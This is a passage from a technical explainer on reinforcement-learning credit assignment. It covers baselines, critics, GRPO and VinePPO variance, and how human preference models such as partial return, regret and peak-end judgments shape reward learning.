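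The probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1, so no change to θ can make all of them more likely. In the term for step t, the algorithm can therefore subtract from S(τ) any quantity determined before the agent acts at that step, without changing the expected gradient.

### Past rewards drop out of a sum

If the score is a sum of rewards, the rewards from before step t are settled quantities of this kind. Removing them leaves the reward-to-go, Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ, and the gradient becomes

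∇J = E[ g₁R₁ + g₂R₂ + … + gₙRₙ ].

Lecturers often justify this step "by causality", since an action can't affect earlier rewards. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, gives a derivation in which the past rewards never appear. The reward at step t depends only on the prefix of the trajectory up to that step, so the expected return is a sum of n expectations, one over prefixes of each length. Differentiating the expectation of rₜ gives the expectation of rₜ(g₁ + … + gₜ), because later actions aren't in the prefix. Collecting the terms that contain gⱼ then gives gⱼ multiplied by the sum of the rewards from step j onwards. The estimator is the same as before, but this derivation shows that the result depends on splitting the score into parts, each settled by a particular step.

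In the three-step task, past rewards can add a lot of noise to the gradient estimate. Suppose the policy has a separate parameter for each step, and the chance of a good step, currently 0.8, is a logistic function of that parameter. Then gₜ is 0.2 for a good step and −0.8 for a bad one, which averages to zero. The true gradient for the third step is 0.16. Multiplying g₃ by the full return gives an estimate with variance 0.57, compared with 0.006 for the reward-to-go.

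For the first step there is no past to remove, so a baseline has to do the work. The standard choice is the value function V(sₜ), which in the three-step task is 2.4 before the first step, 1.6 before the second and 0.8 before the third. Each prediction equals the expected reward of the next step plus the prediction that follows it:

V(sₜ) = E[ rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) ].

A critic is a neural network that learns to predict V. This equation lets it learn from its own later predictions as well as from finished trajectories. Subtracting 2.4 from the return reduces the variance of the estimate for the first step from 0.57 to 0.11.

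The value function isn't always the baseline that gives the lowest variance. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) shows that the lowest-variance baseline that depends only on the prompt is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared length of the score function, which gives unlikely actions more weight. In the example, a bad first step has 16 times the weight of a good one (0.64 against 0.04), so the best baseline is 1.8 instead of 2.4, closer to the return that follows a bad step. This baseline reduces the variance to 0.05.

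The remaining 0.05 comes entirely from luck in the second and third steps. *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (Cheng, Yan and Boots, 2019) splits the variance of each step's gradient term into parts due to what happens before the agent reaches the state, the choice of action there, and what happens afterwards. An ordinary baseline reduces only the part due to the choice of action. In measurements the paper cites from simulated robot tasks, the part due to later events was about as large. Cheng and colleagues therefore add correction terms for the agent's later actions, whose probabilities the algorithm knows. These terms can't remove the variance due to randomness in an unknown environment.

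Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, tested these refinements one at a time on three small problems where a policy builds an object, such as a short DNA sequence, piece by piece. With either the full return or the reward-to-go, training was slow and ended with substantially worse results. Adding a learned value baseline, which predicts future rewards, brought a large improvement and helped much more than dropping past rewards from the return.

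### The all-success rule over ten steps

Suppose the all-success rule applies to a task with ten steps, each good with probability 0.9 regardless of the others. The chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Before step six, the right prediction depends on the first five steps. If all five were good, the expected score is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, because the remaining five must also be good. If any was bad, the expected score is 0.

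The past no longer cancels, because it multiplies the future instead of adding to it. If an earlier step failed, the sixth step doesn't affect the score. After five good steps, a good sixth step raises the expected score from 0.59 to 0.66 and a bad one lowers it to 0. Successive predictions must still be consistent. Since there is no reward until the end, the current prediction must equal the probability-weighted average of the possible next predictions: 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.59.

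The rule can be written as a sum if each step's reward is the change in some function u of the history. The reward-to-go is then the final score minus u(history so far), which is the full score with a history-dependent baseline. Writing the score as a sum therefore doesn't remove the need to keep track of the past.

A baseline that receives only the step number has to average over runs that are still clean and runs that have already failed. Before step six, a run is still clean with probability 0.59, and a clean run then succeeds with probability 0.59, so the average is 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35. This is the overall success rate, so it is the same before every step. Subtracting it leaves the gradient unbiased, because the identity holds for any quantity fixed before the action, even a poor prediction. But in runs that have already failed, the algorithm multiplies g₆ by −0.35, which makes a good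 sixth step less likely in some of them and a bad one less likely in others. These effects cancel on average but add noise. With the correct baseline of 0, these runs would contribute nothing at step six.

The average squared prediction error is 0.23 for the history-blind baseline and 0.14 for the one that uses the record. But a smaller error doesn't guarantee a less noisy gradient, because unlikely actions get extra weight. If the policy has one parameter per step, as before, the baseline that minimizes the gradient's noise is only 0.07 after five good steps, and subtracting the full 0.59 gives a noisier gradient than subtracting nothing. The noise-minimizing baseline still depends on the history, since it is 0 after a failure.

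Information from after the action can also improve a baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly with strangers but wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. An ordinary baseline can't account for Megan's skill, which Alice didn't know beforehand, so the algorithm reinforces Alice's mistakes. Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline can use such hindsight without bias if the information is independent of the action, given what came before it. In the ten-step task, the other nine steps are independent of the sixth. The right prediction with hindsight is 0.9 if all nine were good and 0 otherwise, and its average squared error is 0.03. If the agent changed its later behaviour after a mistake, the later steps would reveal something about the sixth,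 and including them in the baseline would bias the gradient.

### Replacing later outcomes with a prediction

Many algorithms use the critic for more than a baseline. Instead of waiting for the final score, they judge an action by how much the critic's prediction changes after it, a practice called bootstrapping. The simplest version estimates the advantage as

δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ),

where V̂ is the critic's prediction. This removes the noise from later events, but it is only right if V̂ is.

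In the ten-step task, a critic that receives only the step number predicts 0.35 before and after step six, whatever the agent does. The estimated advantage is therefore 0 whether the step is good or bad, although the true advantages are +0.07 and −0.59 if the first five steps were good. The first nine steps get no training signal, and collecting more data doesn't help. If the critic also receives the result of the latest step, its prediction rises from 0 after a bad fifth step to 0.39 after a good sixth (the chance that the other nine steps are good), so the sixth step gets credit even though the run can't succeed.

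Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, analyse the problem for agents that can't observe the full state and must rely on memory. Developers often train such agents in a simulator and give the critic the simulator's true state in place of the agent's history. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent must look at a coloured beacon to find out which of two exits is the good one. The state contains the positions of the agent and the exits but not whether the agent has already seen the beacon, so the state alone doesn't determine how well the agent is likely to do. Baisero and Amato prove that, for such agents, the value of a state is generally a biased estimate of the value of the history and often isn't well defined. They solve this by giving the critic both the state and the history. In experiments with teams of agents, *On Centralized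 Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that critics with both inputs performed about the same as simpler ones in most environments but usually did better in the more complicated or less observable ones.

A common compromise is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the later prediction changes with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, this is the one-step estimate. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward-to-go minus V̂(sₜ), so the critic is only a baseline and its errors cause no bias. Values in between add some bias but are less noisy than λ = 1. In one problem Zykova-Myzina and colleagues studied, λ = 0.7 worked best and 0.9 was substantially worse.

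### When the objective is a comparison

If the original data are comparisons, one can also train the policy to win comparisons directly. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, from Paul Christiano's AI control blog, proposes a general method. Let C(a, a′) be positive if a is better than a′ and negative if it is worse, with C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). The algorithm draws two independent outputs from the current model and follows the gradient of the expected comparison with respect to the first one only, treating the second as a fixed opponent. (With respect to both, the gradient would be zero, because a model's average result against itself is always a tie.)

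If C is the difference between two scores, the method maximizes the expected score in the usual way. It also applies when preferences are intransitive and no such scores exist. C is then the payoff in a zero-sum game, and if training converges, it converges to the game's minimax equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy would play each option a third of the time. Christiano thinks this is acceptable for most purposes, since no alternative reliably outperforms any option that the equilibrium uses.

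What the baseline has to predict depends on C. Suppose C is the difference between two returns, S(τ) − S(τ′). The opponent's trajectory is independent of the agent's actions, so S(τ′) drops out of the expected gradient by the same identity as before. The agent's own past rewards drop out too, so the baseline has to predict only the reward-to-go.

Now suppose the objective is the probability of winning under the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logistic function of the agent's score minus the opponent's. One extra point raises this probability from 0.50 to 0.73 when the scores are level, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 when the agent is four points ahead. The gain from a point therefore depends on both the agent's past rewards and the opponent's score.

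Suppose the opponent in the three-step task finished with two good steps out of three, and the agent has one step left, which will be good with probability 0.8. The expected reward-to-go is 0.8 whatever happened earlier, but the expected chance of winning depends on the agent's first two steps. If both were good, the chance is 0.68, and a good last step makes winning 0.23 more likely than a bad one does. If both were bad, the chance is 0.24 and the difference is 0.15. The baseline therefore needs the current lead as an input. If the opponent's score is unknown, the baseline needs the agent's own past rewards and has to average over possible opponents.

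The best action can also depend on the lead. Suppose an agent can take one certain point or a gamble with an even chance of gaining three or losing one, which also averages one point. When it is four points behind, its chance of winning is 5% with the certain point and 14% with the gamble. When it is four points ahead, its chance is 99% with the certain point and 98% with the gamble. An agent that maximizes expected return is indifferent in both cases. The summed-reward method of 2017 maximizes the expected sum, so its policy can ignore the score so far, but it doesn't maximize the chance that the judge will prefer its trajectory.

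### One verdict at the end of a response

A language model's critic can read the whole prefix of a response, so it need not be biased by missing history. But there is usually only one reward, given at the end. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, points out that the reward-to-go is then the same at every token, so the basic estimator is the same whether we treat the response as one action or thousands. Dropping past rewards would reduce the variance if each token had its own reward, but developers rarely have reliable rewards for individual tokens.

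Without earlier rewards to subtract, the critic has to predict the final score from an unfinished response. If a proof has an error on the first page, the prediction has to reflect that error for as long as the response continues. There are three common ways to get the prediction. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm for RLHF, trains a critic alongside the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) sample several responses to the same prompt and use their average score. A third approach restarts the model from points within the response and measures how often it succeeds.

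The table applies them to the ten-step task before step six.

| Source of the baseline | No failure so far | A failure already | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned critic, if accurate | 0.59 | 0 | A second network |
| Group average | about 0.35 | about 0.35 | Several responses to each prompt |
| Nine rollouts from the current step | 0.59, give or take 0.16 | 0 | Nine continuations at every step |

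### Group averages

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) gives GRPO's usual formula for the advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The group mean estimates the value of the prompt alone, so as a baseline it ignores the steps already taken and has the drawback described for the ten-step task.

RLOO leaves the response's own score out of the average. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that including it biases the estimate, because that score depends on the response's actions. With a group of G responses, the expected gradient shrinks to (G − 1)/G of its true size. Its direction is unchanged, so with eight responses the effect is the same as making the update one eighth smaller. GRPO's division by the standard deviation affects some prompts more than others. The standard deviation is 0.5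 for a prompt the model gets right half the time and 0.3 for one it gets right 10% of the time, so GRPO gives the second prompt relatively more weight than the plain gradient would.

When a reward model is learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, those comparisons determine its scores for that prompt only up to an added constant. Subtracting the group average also removes this constant.

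A baseline that ignores the history can add variance to the gradient estimate. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that in multi-turn conversations, the group baseline (before division by the standard deviation) gives the same expected gradient as using the state's value as a baseline, but adds variance whenever the two baselines differ. The proof needs simplifying assumptions because the state's value isn't always the less noisy baseline, as the ten-step task shows. *SocialRL* concludes that GRPO has a lower signal-to-noise ratio in these conversations.

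Even a constant baseline can be good enough in practice. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant. With a constant of 0, the model learns only from its correct answers, and with a constant of 1, only from its incorrect ones. On science questions, both versions reached about the same accuracy as standard GRPO, whether the training set had 8 questions or 1,024. The identity predicts this if the batches are large enough to average out the noise, although the paper notes that an earlier study of mathematics problems found that learning from incorrect answers worked better.

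Group averages also require several responses per prompt, which leaves fewer prompts if the total number of responses is fixed. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves that, for a given baseline, the variance of the gradient is lowest with one response per prompt. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, eight responses per prompt gave consistently higher variance, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains. One response doesn't provide a group average, so the paper uses a small additional component to predict the score from the model's internal activations.

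### Rollouts from intermediate points

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates the value of a prefix by sampling instead of training a network to predict it. It divides each response into reasoning steps. At the start of each step, the model generates nine continuations of the text so far, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value. A step's advantage is the change in this share from its start to its end, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The value estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations.

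An estimate of this kind can still be very noisy. In the ten-step task, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.23 when there have been no earlier mistakes. This is more than three times the true advantage of a good sixth step, 0.07, but well below the loss of 0.59 from a bad one. With nine rollouts, it is therefore easier to detect a fatal mistake than to confirm that a step was fine. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in their mathematics data changed the chance of success very little, so a method that identifies the few decisive steps may be enough.

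Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and other methods on two sets of mathematics problems, using models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy in every case. Each of its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But it matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time for the small model, and in about 36% of the updates and 66% of the time for the large one. VinePPO used the hyperparameters they had tuned for PPO and differed from PPO only in the source of its value estimates, so the comparison with PPO is good evidence that those estimates caused the improvement.

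They also tested PPO's critic directly, using the average of 256 continuations as the true value of each prefix. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose to 65% during training, compared with 70–90% for the nine-rollout estimates. For most of training, the critic was barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. Its errors also grew as the response got longer. Yet it explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, which made it look well trained. A critic can explain much of that variance by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help to find the step where a solution went wrong.

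Rollouts take more compute as the number of steps increases. A response with ten steps needs about 90 continuations, which may be practical for a short solution but not for a very long one. Zhang also warns that feeding text back into a model to restart a run doesn't restore the exact internal state of the original, which adds noise to the estimates, and doesn't restore an outside environment. If an agent has edited files or sent messages, a rollout from the same text may start from a different situation. Zhang proves that if something outside the text affects the outcome, a record of texts, actions and rewards may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or did harm.

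### Repairing the critic

*VinePPO*'s results don't show that learned critics are always poor. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model that made GRPO popular, argues against learned critics because they are usually about as large as the policy, which adds a lot of memory and computation, and because PPO is very sensitive to the λ in GAE. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics problems.

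A λ of 0.95 in GAE is a problem for long responses. When the only reward comes at the end, its direct weight in a token's advantage estimate falls by 5% for each step back from the end. For a token 100 places before the end, the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Nearly all of that token's training signal therefore comes from changes in the critic's predictions, so errors in those predictions carry over into the gradient.

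*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) tried to fix the critic for long chains of thought, the extended reasoning that models write before they answer. Developers often start the critic from a copy of the reward model, but a reward model scores complete responses, while a critic has to predict how an unfinished one will turn out, as *VAPO* (2025) explains. Standard PPO with such a critic can make responses much shorter and reduce performance. The remedy is to train the critic first on responses from a fixed policy, with their actual final scores as targets, until its predictions are reasonably accurate. The critic also continues to learn with λ = 1, so that the final score reaches the early tokens undiminished, while the policy can use a different λ.

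*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* reports that PPO with both changes significantly outperformed GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model in the same experimental setting, and that removing either change caused a notable drop in performance. This contradicts a general conclusion that GRPO is better for long reasoning, but not the comparison in *DeepSeek-R1*, which used a λ that leaves the early tokens dependent on the critic.

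Whether PPO or GRPO works better can also depend on batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares how closely each method's average gradient matches the direction of the true gradient and how noisy it is. A larger batch averages out the noise of a group baseline but can't correct the bias from an inaccurate critic, so PPO can be better with small batches and GRPO with large ones. The paper finds that critics are most worthwhile when compute is limited, even after counting the compute used to train them.

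## Whether people judge trajectories by adding up steps

The summed-reward method of 2017 assumes that a person comparing two clips adds up the rewards in each and tends to choose the clip with the larger total. Psychologists have tested a similar idea on people's memories of pain, and machine-learning researchers have tested it on people comparing clips of an agent. In both cases, people's choices depended on things that a plain sum leaves out.

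### Memories of pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial began the same way, but the students then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the long one.

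Someone who adds up discomfort can't prefer the long trial, because it contains the whole short trial plus 30 more seconds of pain. The usual explanation for preferring it is the peak-end rule. People remember an experience roughly as the average of its worst and last moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose the discomfort is 8 in each of the first two half-minutes and 5 in the long trial's extra half-minute. The totals are 16 for the short trial and 21 for the long one, but the peak-end averages are 8 and 6.5, so the long trial is remembered as milder.

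The peak-end rule isn't a sum with one term per moment, because making a moment slightly worse affects the peak only if no other moment is worse still. This dependence on other moments violates Debreu's independence condition.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003, *Memories of Colonoscopy*) randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one with a few extra minutes at the end, when the instrument stayed still and hurt less. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant overall.

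However, a sum may predict people's judgments better than these experiments suggest when the experiences are equally long. *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (Alaybek et al., 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of about 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's overall ratings. The average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well, while duration had almost no effect. Ranking experiences of equal length by their average gives the same order as ranking them by their sum. The judges in the 2017 experiments compared clips of equal length, so neglect of duration couldn't have affected their answers, but it could affect a comparison between an agent that took 10 turns and one that took 100.

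### When experiences ought to add up

People might not endorse the peak-end rule on reflection. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, ask how one should work out the total value of an experience from how good or bad each moment feels. They propose three conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
- Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
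- Replacing part of an experience with something that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They prove that these conditions imply a sum over time. One first converts each moment's rating with a function that never decreases, so that a pain of 8 may count for more than twice a pain of 4, and then adds the results. The ratings must already include everything relevant, such as dread or fatigue caused by earlier moments. Otherwise the order could still matter.

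By this standard, the 22 students chose the wrong trial. A reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would reproduce the mistake. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't correct it, because the error is systematic. A developer could therefore have a good reason to use a sum even though it doesn't describe people's choices exactly.

The argument is less convincing for tasks than for experiences. Someone may accept that moments of pain add up without accepting that steps of a proof do. The all-success rule violates the third condition for the same reason that it violates Debreu's independence condition.

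### Two clips with the same total

People who judge clips of an agent also consider where the agent is heading. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip, the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. Most people would presumably prefer the clip in which the agent gets closer.

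Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of optimal ones. Let V\* and Q\* be the value functions of an optimal policy. The regret of a segment is

regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A\*(sₜ, aₜ),

where A\* is the optimal advantage. It is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. If every action has a certain result, then Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward plus V\* of the next state. The intermediate values cancel, leaving

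regret(σ) = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)].

Suppose the agent starts five steps from the goal, so V\* is −5. If it moves two steps closer, its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it moves two steps away, its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With negative regret as the score, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose the clip where the agent moves closer 98% of the time.

Regret and partial return also differ when luck affects the outcome. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was a bad decision on average, so it has positive regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the researcher asks for their preferences. One variant of regret uses the formula with V\*(end) even when chance plays a role, so a lucky outcome lowers the agent's regret.

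### The delivery-van study

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed the amount by $1. Reaching the destination paid $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Either ended the episode. After learning these amounts and practising driving the van, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

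The researchers knew the rewards, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. For each model, they fitted only a scaling factor, then tested the model on held-out answers.

| Model | Average loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

These losses correspond to giving people's answers typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual answers very well. Part of the reason may be that people could answer "same", and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on such an answer.

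Pairs with the same difference in partial return give more direct evidence that people look beyond the rewards in the clip. Among these pairs, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs large enough to test. This result doesn't depend on how well the regret formula as a whole fits the answers.

The participants knew the goal was to maximize the van's earnings, so they had reason to consider where the van would go next. The 2017 judges were told to consider only what happened in the clip, which may have brought their answers closer to partial return.

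Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the human preferences and trained policies on them. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. They had collected some of the pairs of clips specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, it produced policies worse than random driving. The choice of model therefore mattered most when preferences were scarce or the clips were poorly chosen.

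A developer may also be able to change how people judge trajectories. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran three human studies in which they showed people the quantities behind a preference model, trained them to follow the model, or reworded the question. All three had significant effects on people's answers. If a method assumes that people judge by partial return, teaching them to do so may be easier than changing the method.

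### Mistaking advantage for reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but a developer fits a summed-reward model to their answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that the partial-return and regret models both apply Bradley-Terry to a sum of a per-step number g, so the fitting procedure is the same. The fitted g approximates the reward if people compare partial returns, but it approximates the optimal advantage A\* if they compare regrets. In the second case, a developer who treats g as a reward has misinterpreted it.

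This mistake is harmless if the estimate of A\* is perfect. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all other actions have negative advantages, so the highest total an agent can achieve is 0. It achieves this by choosing an optimal action every time, so the optimal policies are the same as for the original reward.

The mistake can make training easier. In the example of the agent walking to a goal, the true reward is −1 whichever way it moves, so it has to learn from later steps which direction is better. The optimal advantage, A\*, is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, so the agent can tell immediately. Using A\* as the reward is a form of potential shaping, with V\* as the function of state. In 100 simulated grid worlds, the standard algorithm Q-learning learned faster from A\*, or from an estimate of it, than from the true reward.

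The three-step task shows how this could help with credit assignment. Suppose the only reward is 1, given at the end if every step was good, and the state records whether any step has been bad. The trajectory 101 has rewards of 0, 0 and 0, but its optimal advantages are 0, −1 and 0. If judges compared segments by regret, the fitted terms could identify the second step as the mistake.

In practice, g is only an estimate, and as with any summed-reward model, the labels don't determine the constant added to every step. Suppose the fitted numbers for the walking agent are all 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. The agent can gain 1 point by stepping towards the goal and back, and can repeat this forever, so an agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum never reaches the goal.

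To test how often this matters, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023, preprint version) compared two ways of using g in 1,080 simulated runs on small grid worlds. One treated g as a reward and found the policy with the highest total. The other chose the action with the highest g in each state. The researchers predicted that treating g as a reward would make the agent avoid finishing if at least one loop (a path back to the same state) had a positive total, and seek an ending if every loop had a negative total. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of these matched the prediction.

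One partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the end of an episode, with a known reward of 0 for every extra step. This moves the highest value of g in each state closer to 0. Choosing the action with the highest g avoids the problem completely, because adding the same constant to g for every action doesn't change which action is best. But this is only appropriate if people judge by regret. If g is an ordinary reward, always choosing the action with the largest immediate reward ignores later rewards.

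Changes to the environment cause another problem. If a new road opens, the true reward of −1 per step still leads the agent to the shortest route, but the old advantages favour the old route because they combine the goal with a particular way of reaching it.

Knox and colleagues use this analysis to reinterpret how chatbots are trained. Developers usually learn a score for each response and train the model to maximize it, without considering later turns of the conversation. If the score is a reward, there is no clear reason to ignore those turns. If it is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for the response's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct. However, the evidence that people judge by regret comes from the delivery game, and people who rate chatbot responses may judge differently.

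### Training a policy directly from regret

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the regret model to train a policy without learning a reward at all. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. If α is the weight of this bonus, the optimal policy π\* satisfies

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s).

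This means the policy's own log-probabilities can replace the advantages in the regret model. Ignoring discounting, the predicted probability that people prefer σ¹ is

logistic(α Σ log π(a¹ₜ | s¹ₜ) − α Σ log π(a²ₜ | s²ₜ)).

Training adjusts π to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. Suppose α is 1 and the policy gives each action in one two-step clip a probability of 0.8 and each action in the other a probability of 0.2. The predicted odds that people prefer the first clip are 0.8² to 0.2², or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%.

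A policy can't make every action in a state more likely at once, which removes the arbitrary constant that causes problems when a developer treats advantages as rewards. Hejna and colleagues also show that direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, is the special case of their method in which the two segments being compared are single steps from the same state.

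Contrastive Preference Learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using clips of 64 steps. With 10,000 comparisons and object positions given directly, it had a higher success rate on five of the six tasks than a method that first learns a reward. With camera images instead, the two methods had roughly equal success rates, but Contrastive Preference Learning trained about 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

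The preferences in these experiments came from a simulated judge that used regret. The results therefore show that the method is efficient when the regret model is right, but they don't show whether people judge by regret.

When data is limited, many policies can fit the same comparisons, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues discourage such policies by giving rejected clips less weight, which pushes the policy to keep the probabilities of recorded actions high.

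### Judges who guess what comes next

The regret model assumes that people recognize optimal behaviour when they see it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that this is unrealistic, especially since one reason for building AI systems is to make better decisions than people can. In their alternative model, people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return:

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁ + V(sₜ).

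Here sₜ is the state where the clip ends, and V is the judge's estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong.

Suppose a robot is looking for treasure on a grid. A judge who wrongly believes that the robot can leave through the left wall and reappear on the right may prefer a clip in which it goes left. A learner that models preferences using regret and treats the wall as solid will infer that the judge wants the robot to be on the left. A learner that uses bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to an error in the judge's V and still recover the goal of reaching the treasure.

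This is possible because two clips that end in the same state have the same V, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards. Comparing clips with different endings then shows what the judge expects to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy prove the rewards recovered this way match the judge's preferences over complete futures. Their proof assumes the judge expects any clip to have only a temporary effect on what follows, which may be unrealistic when mistakes are irreversible.

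The table shows when, according to Marklund and Van Roy, a learner with unlimited comparisons is sure to find a reward function that matches the judge's goals. For judges who use regret, Marklund and Van Roy assume that the learner knows how the environment works.

| How the judge chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
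| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

A learner that assumes partial return can treat a means as an end. A chess player who only wants to win may prefer clips in which a side captures the opponent's queen, and the learner may then learn a reward for capturing queens, as if that were valuable in itself. Marklund and Van Roy think something similar happened in the 2017 experiments, where the learned rewards seemed to include rewards the judges were anticipating.

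The experiment tested the method on two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One judge believed that the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered nearly the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid with 25 positions. Learning was faster when every clip ended in the same state, because the judge's estimate of future reward then cancelled out. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people's choices fit bootstrapped return better than regret.

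### What the judge adds up

Both alternatives to partial return are also sums of per-step terms. Regret is a sum of optimal advantages with the sign reversed. One can write the bootstrapped return as

V(start) + Σ [rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)],

and V(start) cancels when both clips start in the same state. If the judge's V is the true V\* and actions have certain results, the term for each step is again the optimal advantage. The delivery-van study therefore doesn't show that people fail to add up steps. It compared two additive models, and the one that fitted better adds a different quantity.

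The peak-end rule is a more serious challenge to the additive form. A peak-end score is a sum of per-step terms only if the state records the worst moment so far, and most reward models don't record this. For example, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) divides state-action combinations into regions, each with its own reward. It scores a trajectory by counting the steps in each region, so the order of the steps doesn't affect the score. Methods that learn unequal weights for the steps can be more flexible.

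The partial return, regret and bootstrapped return models predict the same choice between two trajectories that start in the same state, continue until the task is over and involve no luck, provided the judge knows that nothing more will happen. In the three-step task with a plain sum, the regret of a complete trajectory is its number of bad steps, so ranking by regret is the same as ranking by return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses comparisons of whole trajectories instead of segments to reduce the problems caused by a wrong model of human preferences, although its experiments use simulated judges.

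Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. Two runs of an agent that browses the web may not, because one may have found better pages by chance. The runs may also differ greatly in length. A person who mostly reads the final message will give the end of the run more weight than a sum would. The students in the cold-water experiment were recalling at most 90 seconds of discomfort, and the participants in the delivery-van study watched short clips, so neither study provides much evidence about how people judge a transcript of several hundred thousand tokens.

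## Fitting per-step rewards to whole-trajectory comparisons

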